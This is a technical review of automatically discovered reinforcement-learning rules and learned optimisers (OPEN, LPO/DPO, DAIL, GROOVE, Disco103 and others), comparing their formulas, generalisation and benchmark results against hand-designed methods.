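The best learned optimisers now beat a well-tuned AdamW at training language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They match or beat Muon, a hand-designed optimiser, on the smaller models, but Muon wins on the largest, so it is still the better choice for large language models. Even so, it is remarkable that an update rule learned from 8 × 8 images works at all on a language model about a million times larger than the networks used in its meta-training.

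One of the Muon comparisons isolates the contribution of the learned network. Moudgil and colleagues tested a variant of Celo2 that differs from Muon only in orthogonalising the network's output instead of a running average of the gradient. On the 124-million-parameter model, the variant reached a final loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. The variant had the lower loss for most of the run, but by the end the network had almost no advantage over the running average. The standard version of Celo2 finished slightly behind both, at 3.3679.

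ELO-Celo2 depends on Muon even more, since Muon worked best as the expert to imitate. Its wins on the smaller models therefore show that meta-training can refine a good hand-designed rule, but not that it could have found an equally good rule without one.

Both kinds of optimiser still need tuning. Celo2's best learning rate fell by a factor of 23 between the 30-million and the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and AdamW's by a factor of about 99. On ImageNet, the learned optimisers also needed stronger random distortions of the training images, because they overfitted with the distortions that suited AdamW. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest meta-training on more tasks and combining ELO with existing methods that adjust a model's starting weights and learning rates to its size.

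Learned optimisers can also add computing time. With orthogonalisation, Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long as Adam, although a simpler version without it takes the same time. Choi and colleagues' optimiser more than doubled the time per step on a small GPT model.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder

In supervised learning, targets such as the correct label for a picture of a handwritten 2 stay fixed, but bootstrapped targets in reinforcement learning change whenever the agent's predictions do. In the worked example from the first section, if the agent later lowers its estimate of the next state's value from 2 to 1, the target falls from 2.8 to 1.9, although nothing in the environment has changed. The agent's data change too, because each update alters its behaviour, which affects what it sees.

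The gradients reflect these changes. Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, recorded them while an A2C agent learned a grid world. Halfway through training, most were around 0.001 in size, and at the end many were exactly zero. A learned optimiser has to handle all these stages. During meta-training, it also affects the data. A poor optimiser produces a poor agent, and the uninformative experience that agent collects gives the outer loop little to improve the optimiser with.

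Their optimiser, Optim4RL, has two remedies. The first is to train several agents in parallel and restart them at staggered times, so each meta-training update includes gradients from early, middle and late stages. This raised the average return from 5,038 to 6,421 on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and from 6,557 to 8,440 on a simulated humanoid. The second remedy is to build the form of Adam into the update:

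$$\Delta\theta=-\alpha\,\frac{\text{sign}(g)\,e^{o_1}}{\sqrt{e^{o_2}+\epsilon}}$$

Two small recurrent networks produce $o_1$ and $o_2$ from the history of gradients, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Every weight moves against its current gradient, and the networks determine only how far. A version with a less restricted formula failed on all four test tasks.

After meta-training on six grid worlds, Optim4RL was competitive with Adam on simulated robots and scored far higher than VeLO on Ant. Lan and colleagues estimated VeLO's score from a published graph rather than running it themselves. The grid-world agents used A2C and the robots used PPO, so Optim4RL also transferred from one learning algorithm to another.

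### OPEN: inputs for specific difficulties

In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave OPEN's network more information and more freedom instead of restricting the update. They started from three known difficulties and the existing methods for addressing each.

| Difficulty | Existing remedy | What OPEN has |
|---|---|---|
| The data keep changing | Learning-rate schedules | Two inputs: progress through the current batch of experience, and through the whole of training |
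| The agent's network loses plasticity, its ability to learn new things | Resetting the last layers or inactive units | Two inputs: the position of the weight's layer, and how inactive the unit it feeds is |
| The agent settles too early on a mediocre policy | Adding noise to the policy's weights | A random term in the policy's updates, with a learned size |

OPEN measures a unit's inactivity, or dormancy, by dividing its average absolute output by the average for its layer. If the four units in a layer have average absolute outputs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the layer's average is 1, so their scores are also 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the last unit is dormant. In a network that uses ReLU, such a unit usually stays dormant because the gradients of the weights leading into it are zero. Adam then has no gradient from which to compute an update, but OPEN can still change those weights at random.

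For a weight in the policy network, OPEN first computes

$$u=c_1\,d\,\exp(c_2 k)+c_3\,\delta\,\epsilon$$

where $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are small constants, d, k and δ are the network's outputs, and ε is now a random number from a normal distribution. The first part resembles the 2022 design. The second adds noise, whose size δ can depend on all the inputs, so the network can for instance add more noise early in training or near dormant units. The program then subtracts the average of u over all weights, which keeps the agent's weights from drifting to extreme values, and subtracts the result from the weight.

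The outer loop scored only the final return, so it never directly rewarded OPEN for exploring or keeping units active. Meta-training took on the order of one GPU-month.

Goldie and colleagues first trained and tested OPEN on one task at a time. In three of four simplified Atari games, it significantly outperformed every other optimiser they tried, including Adam, VeLO and Lion (a formula found by automated search). When a single optimiser had to work for all four games, OPEN was the only learned one to beat Adam overall. Another version, trained only on grid worlds and small agents, beat Adam in every unfamiliar grid world and with every size of agent they tried. On Craftax-Classic, a survival game with completely different rules, it did almost as well as Adam tuned for that game and much better than Adam tuned on the grid worlds.

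These results are promising, but each version of OPEN came from a single meta-training run, so it is unclear how much another run would differ. The multi-game score also gave more weight to games where Adam does badly, because the researchers divided each return by Adam's. Optim4RL did worse than OPEN on all five single tasks, but it may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers set its learning rate to a tenth of Adam's instead of tuning it, which would have taken too much compute.

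Researchers tested which parts of OPEN matter by removing one at a time and training 17 optimisers for each version on a shortened form of the game Breakout. Every removal lowered the return. Removing the dormancy input had a drastic effect and left many more units dormant.

The researchers tested the random term on Deep Sea, a task in which each step to the right carries a small penalty, but going right every time earns a large reward. Following the gradient leads the agent left. OPEN performed poorly here until they let it learn separate updates for the policy and the value function. The random term then helped in the larger versions of the task, where the agent must go right more times in a row, and slightly reduced the return in the smaller ones. OPEN added more noise in larger versions, though it had no input for their size.

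Celo2 complicates the case for optimisers designed for reinforcement learning. It has none of OPEN's extra inputs and was trained only on image classification, yet it matched a tuned AdamW on three Atari-style games where VeLO stagnated. One possible reason is that VeLO sets its own step sizes, whereas Moudgil and colleagues tuned Celo2's learning rate for each game. A general-purpose update direction may therefore be enough to match Adam in reinforcement learning, while beating it may require information about the agent, such as which units are dormant. Testing this would require comparing OPEN and Celo2 directly, with equal tuning.

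## Rules written as formulas or code

DiscoRL, OPEN and Celo2 are neural networks, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about how they will behave by reading their weights. Lion, one of the optimisers that OPEN outperformed, also came from an automated search, but it is a short formula. Symbolic rules such as Lion are written as formulas or readable programs. They need very little memory, and people can analyse them with ordinary mathematics. Researchers obtain symbolic rules by evolving programs, by fitting a formula to a trained network, or by asking a language model to write code.

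### Evolving programs

A computer can store a formula as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables and constants at the ends. An evolutionary search keeps a population of trees and scores each one by using it as a rule. Mutation adds or changes a variable, constant or operation, and crossover swaps branches between two trees. The trees with the best scores go on to the next round. Starting from gradient descent, for example, two lucky mutations could produce the main part of Adam:

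$$-\alpha g\;\rightarrow\;-\alpha m\;\rightarrow\;-\alpha\frac{m}{\sqrt v}$$

One mutation replaces the gradient g with its running average m, and the other inserts the division by √v. Most random changes are useless or break the program, so the search may have to test a very large number of candidates.

Co-Reyes and colleagues brought this approach to reinforcement learning in 2021 by evolving loss functions, which they represented as graphs. According to *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022), this and similar searches improved performance on simple tasks, but the resulting algorithms are not guaranteed to be correct.

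Lion, published in 2023, is the best-known optimiser from such a search. Its name, short for "evolved sign momentum", refers to its update, which uses the sign of a running average of gradients. The search began with hand-designed optimisers such as AdamW in its population, but a single run still evaluated 30,000 functions, according to Goldie and colleagues.

That number is manageable in supervised learning, where a short training run can score an optimiser. In reinforcement learning, every score also requires simulated play. Evolution strategies reduce the delay by training many agents at once on one GPU, which works because variants of a network perform the same calculation with different numbers. Evolved programs each perform a different calculation, so they are much harder to run in parallel. Goldie and colleagues left direct symbolic search out of their experiments for this reason.

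Searches on very small problems are still practical. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, evolved formulas for training three tiny networks on ten curve-fitting problems, with ten passes through the data. In 25 of the 30 cases, the search found a formula that beat the best of eight tuned standard optimisers. However, each formula was scored on the same case it was evolved for, so the search could tailor it to that case. Several of the best standard optimisers also used the largest learning rate available, so a wider range might have narrowed the gap. The 25 formulas shared no single form, which makes it less likely that the search had found a generally better optimiser.

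### Fitting a formula to a trained network

Symbolic distillation separates finding a good rule from writing it down. Researchers first train a neural network to act as the rule, then search for a formula that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. They can score each candidate formula by comparing its outputs with the network's, without any new training runs.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, did this with the LSTM optimiser of Andrychowicz and colleagues. They recorded the LSTM's weight changes as it trained small image classifiers, and gave the formula search the latest 20 gradients as inputs. One of the resulting formulas was

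$$\Delta\theta_t=0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\Big[\text{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)-1\Big]$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step t and the $c_i$ are fitted constants. The factor in front shrinks as training goes on, and at step 100 it is about a seventh of its value at step 10. The sum combines recent gradients, much as momentum does. The erfc function, minus 1, always lies between −1 and 1, so one enormous gradient cannot cause an enormous step. An engineer would recognise all three as standard techniques: a learning-rate schedule, momentum and gradient clipping.

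The formula only approximates the network, though, and some of its terms may be artifacts of the fit. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on optimisers whose formulas they already knew. It recovered plain gradient descent exactly. For Adam, it recovered a formula that had the right general shape and explained 89% of the variation in Adam's updates, but included asinh terms that are not in Adam. Someone who did not already know Adam's formula could have mistaken those terms for a discovery.

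Replacing the networks with formulas also worsened performance on a slightly larger classifier, where the loss rose from 0.08 to 0.09 for the best learned optimiser and from 0.19 to 0.33 for another. The formula's low memory use partly made up for this, because it let Zheng and colleagues tune the formula's constants while training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters. With the tuned formula, ResNet-50 reached 95.40% accuracy, compared with 95.31% for the best setting of ordinary gradient descent with momentum. This difference is too small to show that the formula was better.

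### Reading a formula off LPO

Lu and colleagues did the most successful distillation in reinforcement learning by hand. They trained Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), the network that replaces PPO's drift function, and then wrote a formula that imitates it.

A drift function f of the probability ratio r and the advantage A keeps Mirror Learning's guarantee only if it meets the three conditions from the first section: f is never negative, f is zero at r = 1, and its slope is zero there too. Because of the last condition, the penalty does not affect the direction of the first small step. LPO meets all three through its structure:

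$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\tilde f-\xi+\text{ReLU}\big([\,r-\text{clip}(r,1\pm\epsilon)\,]A\big)\Big)$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the output of a small network and ξ is 0.000001. The outer ReLU sets negative values to zero. At r = 1 both $\tilde f$ and the PPO term are zero, and subtracting ξ keeps the result at zero for a short distance on either side, so the slope at r = 1 is also zero. If $\tilde f$ were zero everywhere, the rule would be PPO with a negligible change. The search therefore started near PPO and would have been expected to stay there if PPO's penalty had been the best possible.

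The search used evolution strategies to test 32 variants in each of 672 rounds, about 21,500 training runs in all. Each run trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant for 30 million steps. The whole search took two days on four GPUs.

All eight of LPO's inputs are calculated from r and A. Lu and colleagues had limited the inputs partly to make the result easier to analyse. With only two quantities, they could draw a map of the whole rule, showing for every combination of r and A whether LPO pushes the action's probability up or down. They then looked for a formula with the same main features and called the result Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

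$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(u-c\,\tanh(u/c)\big)$$

If the advantage A is zero or positive, u is (r − 1)A and c is 2. If A is negative, u is A log r and c is 0.6. This formula also meets the three conditions. ReLU is never negative, and at r = 1 both r − 1 and log r are zero, so u and f are zero. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 at x = 0, so the slopes of the two terms inside the ReLU cancel at r = 1.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 and an update has raised its probability by half, so r = 1.5. With ε = 0.2, the PPO penalty is

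$$(1.5-1.2)\times 1=0.3$$

and the DPO penalty is

$$0.5-2\tanh(0.25)\approx 0.5-0.490=0.010$$

The unpenalised objective is 1.5, which PPO reduces to 1.2 and DPO to about 1.49. The slopes matter more because they determine how the agent updates its policy. PPO's objective is flat beyond r = 1.2, whereas DPO's still rises at 94% of the unpenalised rate.

DPO makes more cautious updates when the advantage is very large. At r = 1.5, the penalty cancels 93% of the push from an advantage of 8, leaving it weaker than the push from an advantage of 1. Lu and colleagues suggest that this protects the agent from mistakes in its value function, since an extreme advantage may be an error.

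The rule for bad actions was more surprising. With an advantage of −1 and r = 0.5, PPO's objective is again flat, but DPO's slopes upwards, so the agent raises the action's probability again. For this advantage, the slope changes sign at r ≈ 0.56. The agent therefore makes an apparently bad action less likely but still tries it occasionally, which Lu and colleagues call "rollback".

Their explanation is that making a promising action more likely can help the agent explore something new, whereas making a poor one less likely always reduces exploration. PPO clips updates for good and bad actions in the same way. On Ant, agents trained with LPO and DPO kept a significantly higher policy entropy than those trained with PPO, although neither LPO nor DPO contains a separate entropy bonus.

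In tests on simulated robots with ten random seeds and PPO's own settings, DPO performed as well as LPO, and both beat PPO on most of the robots. This is good evidence that the formula captures what made LPO work. The map of LPO also had sharp spikes near r = 1, but adding them to DPO did not improve it, so they were probably a by-product of the network's design. The formula is therefore more useful than an exact copy, because researchers can leave out a feature and train new agents to see whether it mattered.

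Starting the search near PPO was important. In another search, Lu and colleagues trained a drift network from scratch on several robots, using 350 TPUs for two days. The resulting rule performed much worse than LPO. It clipped updates at a particular ratio, as PPO does, but only for negative advantages. Lu and colleagues also warn that LPO may have adapted to details of the PPO program it was built on, which its programmers had optimised for speed.

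### Language models that write the rule

A language model can propose code that already makes sense as a learning rule, so a search can succeed with far fewer candidates. DiscoPOP, a 2024 system for finding loss functions that train language models on human preferences, established the usual procedure. The language model receives existing rules and their scores and writes a new rule. The system trains a model with the new rule, adds its score to the prompt, and repeats the process. Goldie and colleagues say that such searches generally test tens of candidates, rather than the thousands tested in symbolic evolution.

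Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, searched for one small part of an algorithm, the reward-assignment function. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent receives no rewards from the environment and instead copies an expert's recorded behaviour. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The algorithm uses the discriminator to estimate x, the logarithm of the ratio of how often the expert takes a given action in a given state to how often the agent does. The reward-assignment function then turns x into the agent's reward.

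The search started with four human-designed functions and asked GPT-4.1-mini to combine pairs of them into better ones. In three hours it tested 200 candidates on a simplified Space Invaders. Each candidate trained an agent, and its score was the distance between the agent's behaviour and the expert's. The winner, which gave its name to Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), was

$$r(x)=0.5\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)\,[\tanh(x)+1]$$

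On Space Invaders, DAIL brought the agent 20% closer to the expert than GAIL, the best of the four starting functions, and raised its return by 12.5%. It also beat all four on two other small games. On simulated robots, it led on most measures, though one of the four had a slightly higher median score. When Chirra and colleagues varied how they trained the discriminator, DAIL beat GAIL under only three of five methods.

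To find out why the one-line formula works, Chirra and colleagues recorded the values of x that occurred in training. Most lay between −1 and 0, while values near −2 came from almost random behaviour. At x = −2, where the agent takes an action about seven times as often as the expert, GAIL's reward is 0.127, or 18% of its reward at x = 0. DAIL's is 0.002, or less than 1%. DAIL thus gives almost no reward for random behaviour but still distinguishes between mediocre and good behaviour. When tested separately, the sigmoid and tanh parts both did worse than the full formula.

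The DAIL paper's ethics statement says that discovering DAIL automatically "obscures its properties and behavior", and calls analyzing them both challenging and essential. This warning applies even to a formula with a single variable. Anyone can calculate the reward for a given x, but the effect of that reward depends on which values of x arise in training, and the formula doesn't include that information. DAIL also lacks the theoretical guarantees of the older functions, because the search dropped the mathematical conditions they were derived from.

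Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, searched for almost the whole learning procedure. Each candidate was a program that computed a loss and could add its own networks, such as a model of the environment. To encourage unfamiliar solutions, the researchers banned actor-critic methods, temporal-difference errors and bootstrapped values. They had the language model rewrite a whole component at a time because small edits to a complete training program usually break it.

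The researchers ran the search twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus. In each of ten generations, every population in a run received 24 new candidates, and each candidate trained 25 agents, five in each of five environments. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs. The programs from Claude 4.5 Opus scored much lower, so the researchers continued only with the best program from each GPT-5.2 run.

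Both programs, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, learn to predict how the environment will respond to actions. CG-FPD uses these predictions to plan a few steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plans, while DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy by differentiating through the predictions. The table shows six of the ten test environments. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

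| Environment | Used in the search | Best hand-designed method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,988.5 (SAC) | 2,407.9 | 2,103.8 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595.3 (SAC) | 1,603.8 | 1,297.6 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO and SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

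The large gain on Swimmer shows that a search can find a useful method without the usual value function. But the scores come from the peak of each training run, and the new programs often failed to stay at that level. The researchers also tuned the programs' internal settings after the search and reported the best result for each environment. When they added a bootstrapped value function to CG-FPD, its best scores fell on all three tasks they tested but varied less between runs. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their programs recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new ones.

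### What readability costs

These studies used different tasks and baselines, so their results do not show which way of finding a rule is best. Goldie and colleagues tested five methods under the same conditions. Black-box learning trains a neural network as the rule. Two forms of distillation then train a second network to copy the first, one with a network of the same size and the other with layers half as wide. Symbolic distillation fits a formula to the original network. In the fifth, OpenAI's o3-mini writes candidate rules as code, following the DiscoPOP procedure.

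The researchers applied these methods to LPO, LPG, two versions of OPEN, and a simpler optimiser that receives only the weight, its gradient and six running averages. They trained most rules on either Ant or a set of small Atari-style games, and they trained LPG on grid worlds. The tests covered four of those games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and the survival game Craftax-Classic.

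| Rule | In its training environments | In new environments |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | All distilled versions close to the original; language model clearly worse | Language model best |
| Simple optimiser | Language model best | Language model best |
| OPEN without memory | Language model and formula failed | Language model and formula failed; same-size copy sometimes slightly better than the original |
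| OPEN with memory | Original strong; copies poor | Language model better than the original |
| LPG | No comparison | Both copies had a higher average than the original, with more uncertainty |

The language model's rules did well in new environments because they resembled rules that people had already tested on a wide range of problems. Its versions of LPO were close to PPO, the rule it had started from, and its best replacement for the recurrent OPEN was very similar to Adam. The optimisers it proposed also used a learning rate tuned for each test environment, which gave them information that the black-box optimisers did not have.

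Goldie and his co-authors note that Lion's inventors expected symbolic rules to generalise better than neural networks. But in experiments by Goldie's team, formulas distilled from networks rarely improved on the original networks. The evidence suggests that rules generalise well because they stay close to a proven algorithm, and that being readable is not enough.

Symbolic distillation failed on OPEN because OPEN has too many inputs. Each extra input increases the number of possible expression trees, which also grows exponentially with tree size. The search mostly settled on simple formulas that returned nearly the same output whatever the input. Two of the distilled optimisers produced undefined values in new environments.

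Recurrent rules are even harder to write as formulas, because an ordinary formula has no memory and must receive past values as extra inputs. Zheng and colleagues could do this because their optimiser had one input, so a window of 20 steps required 20 variables. LPG has 19 inputs, so the same window would require 380. Goldie and colleagues considered this computationally infeasible and did not attempt it for LPG or for the recurrent OPEN, which has 20 inputs.

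The language model also had difficulty with OPEN. Although it received a description of every input, many of its programs crashed, and those that ran could not make good use of the additional information. It had no existing algorithm to start from for LPG, because no published algorithm uses a prediction vector without a fixed meaning. The researchers summarised the practical differences as follows:

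| Method | Extra play needed | Time to find the rule | Speed of the rule | Interpretability | Ability to handle complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Same-size copy | None | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Smaller copy | None | Medium | Medium | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | None | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

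Distilled formulas rate only "medium" for interpretability because they tend to contain many unexplained constants. The language model describes its idea in words as it writes the code, but the description covers only what the code is meant to do, so the DAIL study had to measure what its rule did in training.

The comparison is limited because each rule came from a single search and o3-mini is much older than the models now available. Newer models might handle many inputs better. Symbolic distillation has a more basic problem, which is the size of the search space. For now, the rules that use the most information about the agent, such as OPEN, LPG and DiscoRL, are the hardest to put into a readable form.

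### Generating discovery tasks

Better language models will not be enough without better tests. Existing benchmarks for systems that discover algorithms contain 7 to 75 tasks, and they usually test a new algorithm on the same problems it was developed on. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, which can generate about 100 billion tasks. In one example, an AI agent has to write a loss function and a network design for reinforcement learning. The agent can experiment on Ant and the game Freeway, and DiscoGen then tests its code on two environments the agent did not know about. Before the test, DiscoGen restores every file the agent was not supposed to change, so the agent cannot raise its score by altering the evaluation.

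The number of tasks comes from combining parts. In a field with m replaceable parts of an algorithm, d datasets and b variants of the basic program, DiscoGen can create

$$6\,b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

tasks. The 6 covers three goals and two starting points. The first bracket counts the ways to choose at least one part for the agent to write, and the other counts the ways to divide the datasets between development, testing and neither. With only two parts, three datasets and one variant, there are already 216 tasks. Many of them are therefore close relatives, and the variety of problems is much smaller than the total suggests.

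The developers used DiscoGen to tune the instructions they gave an AI agent. Instructions tuned on a wider range of tasks led to better algorithms, even in fields left out of the tuning. Tasks can start from a working algorithm or an empty function, so researchers can measure how much a system's discoveries depend on the hand-designed rule it was given.

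## Where discovered rules keep working and where they fail

A discovered rule is only useful if it works in environments that were not used to find it, and a good score during the search is weak evidence that it will. *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (2019) gave an early example with MetaGenRL, a method that learns a loss function. On a lunar-landing task, MetaGenRL did marginally better than PPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, when its training environments were of the same kind, but worse than both when they were of a different kind.

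Jackson and colleagues point out that hand-designed algorithms also lose performance on new tasks. A discovered rule's lower score on a new task is therefore not enough by itself to show that the rule is worse. A more useful test compares the rule with an established algorithm in the same unfamiliar environment, and with its own untrained version to check that the search improved it.

### Choosing training worlds by regret

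Jackson and colleagues found that the number and design of the training grid worlds affected how well Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) transferred to simplified Atari games. Their method, GROOVE, keeps LPG's architecture and meta-gradients and changes only the training worlds, which it chooses automatically.

Random generation is inefficient because instructive worlds are rare. Walls that form a maze make exploration hard, for example, but random placement seldom produces a maze. Picking the worlds where agents score worst doesn't work either, because many of them are impossible. GROOVE instead looks for high regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent got:

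$$\text{regret}(\eta,\phi)=V_\phi(\eta^*_\phi)-V_\phi(\eta)$$

Here φ is a grid world, $V_\phi(\eta)$ is the expected final return of an agent that trained there with rule η, and $\eta^*_\phi$ is the best possible rule for that world. An impossible world has zero regret because even the best rule would fail. Nobody can compute the best rule for every world, so Jackson and colleagues put a hand-designed algorithm, usually A2C, in its place. They call the result algorithmic regret:

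$$V_\phi(\text{A2C})-V_\phi(\eta)$$

If an A2C agent finishes training with a return of 0.9 and an agent trained by the current rule finishes with 0.4, the world's algorithmic regret is 0.5. If both finish with 0.9, or both with 0, the regret is zero. At the end of each lifetime, GROOVE computes this number and updates a store of high-regret worlds. New lifetimes take their worlds from the store or the random generator. Each measurement requires two complete training runs, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues filtered random worlds instead of training another network to design them.

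To test whether algorithmic regret identifies useful training worlds, the researchers trained LPG, ranked 10,000 new worlds by the trained rule's regret, and trained new rules on the highest-ranked ones. At every set size, these rules transferred better to the simplified Atari games than rules trained on the same number of random worlds. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, because larger sets had to include worlds with lower regret.

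The full method, GROOVE, also beat LPG. On unseen grid worlds, the two did about equally well on the easier half, but LPG fell short of 75% of A2C's return on almost three times as many worlds as GROOVE did. On Atari, with five runs per game, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, and they tied on Montezuma's Revenge. Since the two share an architecture, the gain came from the choice of training worlds. The best hand-designed algorithms still outperformed both.

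Grid worlds are simple enough that Jackson and colleagues could compute the optimal policy and measure regret against that too, but choosing training worlds this way led to worse transfer than using regret against A2C on all four simplified Atari games. They suggest that regret against the optimal policy favors artificially difficult worlds because it doesn't account for training time. A2C also has to learn, so a large gap means the new rule fails to learn something that an existing algorithm can. However, GROOVE tends to pass over worlds where A2C fails, even if a better rule could succeed there.

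### A rule from random neural games

Gaspard went further from human-designed games and used random neural networks as training environments. The state of each game is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1. The agent chooses one of four actions, a fixed random network computes the next state, and the episode ends after 128 steps. Two more random networks determine the reward:

$$r=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{a\neq a^*(s)\}+\tfrac12 f(s')$$

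The first network prescribes an action a\*(s) for every state, and the agent loses 0.5 points whenever it chooses another. The second, f, gives the next state a score between −1 and 1. If that score is 0.6, the agent receives 0.3 for the prescribed action and −0.2 for any other. A different action may still be better if it leads to states with higher scores.

Many random games are useless for training, so Gaspard kept only those in which two separately trained agents beat every constant action and every simple repeating pattern he tried. The agents learned action values with Double DQN, a variant of the established DQN method. He chose sixteen of the games that passed and used the DiscoRL procedure to train a rule called GREMLIN on them.

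GREMLIN did better than its untrained version on all 26 games tested: the sixteen training games, four more random games, and six designed by people. It closed on average 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on the four extra random games, and between 19% and 65% of the gap between its untrained version and DQN on the six human-designed games. These measures are comparable because the untrained rule scored almost the same as random play on the random games. GREMLIN therefore learned something general, but it worked much less well outside the family of games it was trained on.

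Gaspard also tested the published Disco103 rule on the human-designed games. The table gives average returns for five agents after 4 million steps.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
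| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

DQN beat GREMLIN on every game. Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest but lost to it on the other four. Its lead on Seaquest is uncertain because the best single agent there used DQN.

The last four games are Atari games, so they were in Disco103's training set. Yet in Breakout it barely improved on an untrained rule. Gaspard's agents had small networks with 64 units per layer and read the console's 128 bytes of memory, while Oh and colleagues gave their DiscoRL agents large image-processing networks and trained them on Atari for 200 million steps. An environment's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a rule was trained on the same problem. Gaspard changed the network, the input and the length of training together, so it is unclear which of them hurt Disco103.

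The comparison also slightly favors DQN, because its agents always took their best action in the tests, while the others sampled actions from their policies. GREMLIN comes from a single search on a modest budget, so its results show that random games can produce a working rule but don't show how good such a rule could become.

### Longer training and changing tasks

The length of training affected these rankings. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost always failed at Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing itself above a line. By 4 million steps, four of the five had learned it. Disco103's score on Qbert rose from 327 to 874 over the same period, whereas DQN hardly improved on Acrobot or Space Invaders. Short tests can therefore favour DQN. Changing the rule itself may be part of the remedy. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that rules work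 better at training lengths not used in the search if they take into account how far the agent is through its lifetime.

The agent's settings matter too. When Luo trained agents with Disco103 on a larger version of the catching game, a learning rate of 0.01 brought them close to their final level after about 133,000 steps, with a score of 0.974 out of 1. A rate of 0.0003 took about 500,000 steps but led to 0.995. Comparing settings after a fixed number of training steps can favour whichever one learns fastest.

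Luo also tested tasks without episodes, which never reset. In a catching game with a continuously bouncing ball, Disco103 scored 0.94, DQN 0.77 and A2C 0.006. In a tracking task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 0.73. On Deep Sea, the exploration task where the agent has to keep moving right, Disco103, A2C and DQN solved most runs up to a depth of 12 steps and became unreliable beyond that, while PPO reached only 8. In these small tasks, Disco103 performed competently under a wide range of conditions but had no general advantage over older algorithms.

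Luo reversed the effect of the actions partway through the catching game, so that an agent had to relearn which way each action moved the paddle. Disco103 seemed to recover much faster than DQN, but the difference came from how long each system kept old data, not from the discovered rule. DQN was still learning from a large store of experience from before the reversal. When its store had the same capacity as Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly better, and when Luo emptied the store at the reversal, DQN was clearly ahead.

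### Partners that also learn

Each agent in DiscoRL's search learned in an environment with no other learners. When an agent has a learning partner, its behaviour affects what the partner learns, and the partner's new behaviour then changes the agent's task. Luo and Li tested Disco103 on two-agent cooperative tasks and compared it with MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO.

A team's score can be misleading in such tasks, since one partner may make up for the other's mistakes. Luo and Li therefore saved both policies before and after training and tested all four combinations. Let $J_{00}$ be the return of the two untrained policies, $J_{11}$ that of the two trained ones, $J_{10}$ that of the trained agent with the untrained partner, and $J_{01}$ the reverse. The team's improvement then splits into three parts:

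$$J_{11}-J_{00}=(J_{10}-J_{00})+(J_{01}-J_{00})+(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00})$$

The first is the agent's own improvement, the second is the partner's, and the third is the improvement that appears only when the two trained policies are paired.

In a navigation task where both agents had to reach their goals, a team trained with Disco103 improved its return by 1.07. But when paired with the untrained partner, the trained agent scored 0.12 less than its untrained version. The partner's improvement and the habits the two agents developed together must therefore account for a gain of 1.19. With ten unfamiliar partners, the agent's return was about the same as before training. The team's learning curve alone was therefore a misleading measure of how well the agent was learning.

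Results from hand-designed rules can be misleading in the same way. In a task where one agent shelters the other from the wind, a team trained with MAPPO improved by 1.46, but its agent improved by only 0.25 with unfamiliar partners. With Disco103, the corresponding improvements were 1.45 and 0.80.

With eight times as much training on the navigation task, Disco103's agent no longer did worse on its own account, and it improved more than MAPPO's with unfamiliar partners (1.38 against 1.25). Yet Disco103's agent and its unfamiliar partner both reached their goals in only 46% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Luo and Li explain that Disco103's teams settled into compromises that reduced the distance to the goals without getting both agents there. The return still rose because it rewarded getting closer.

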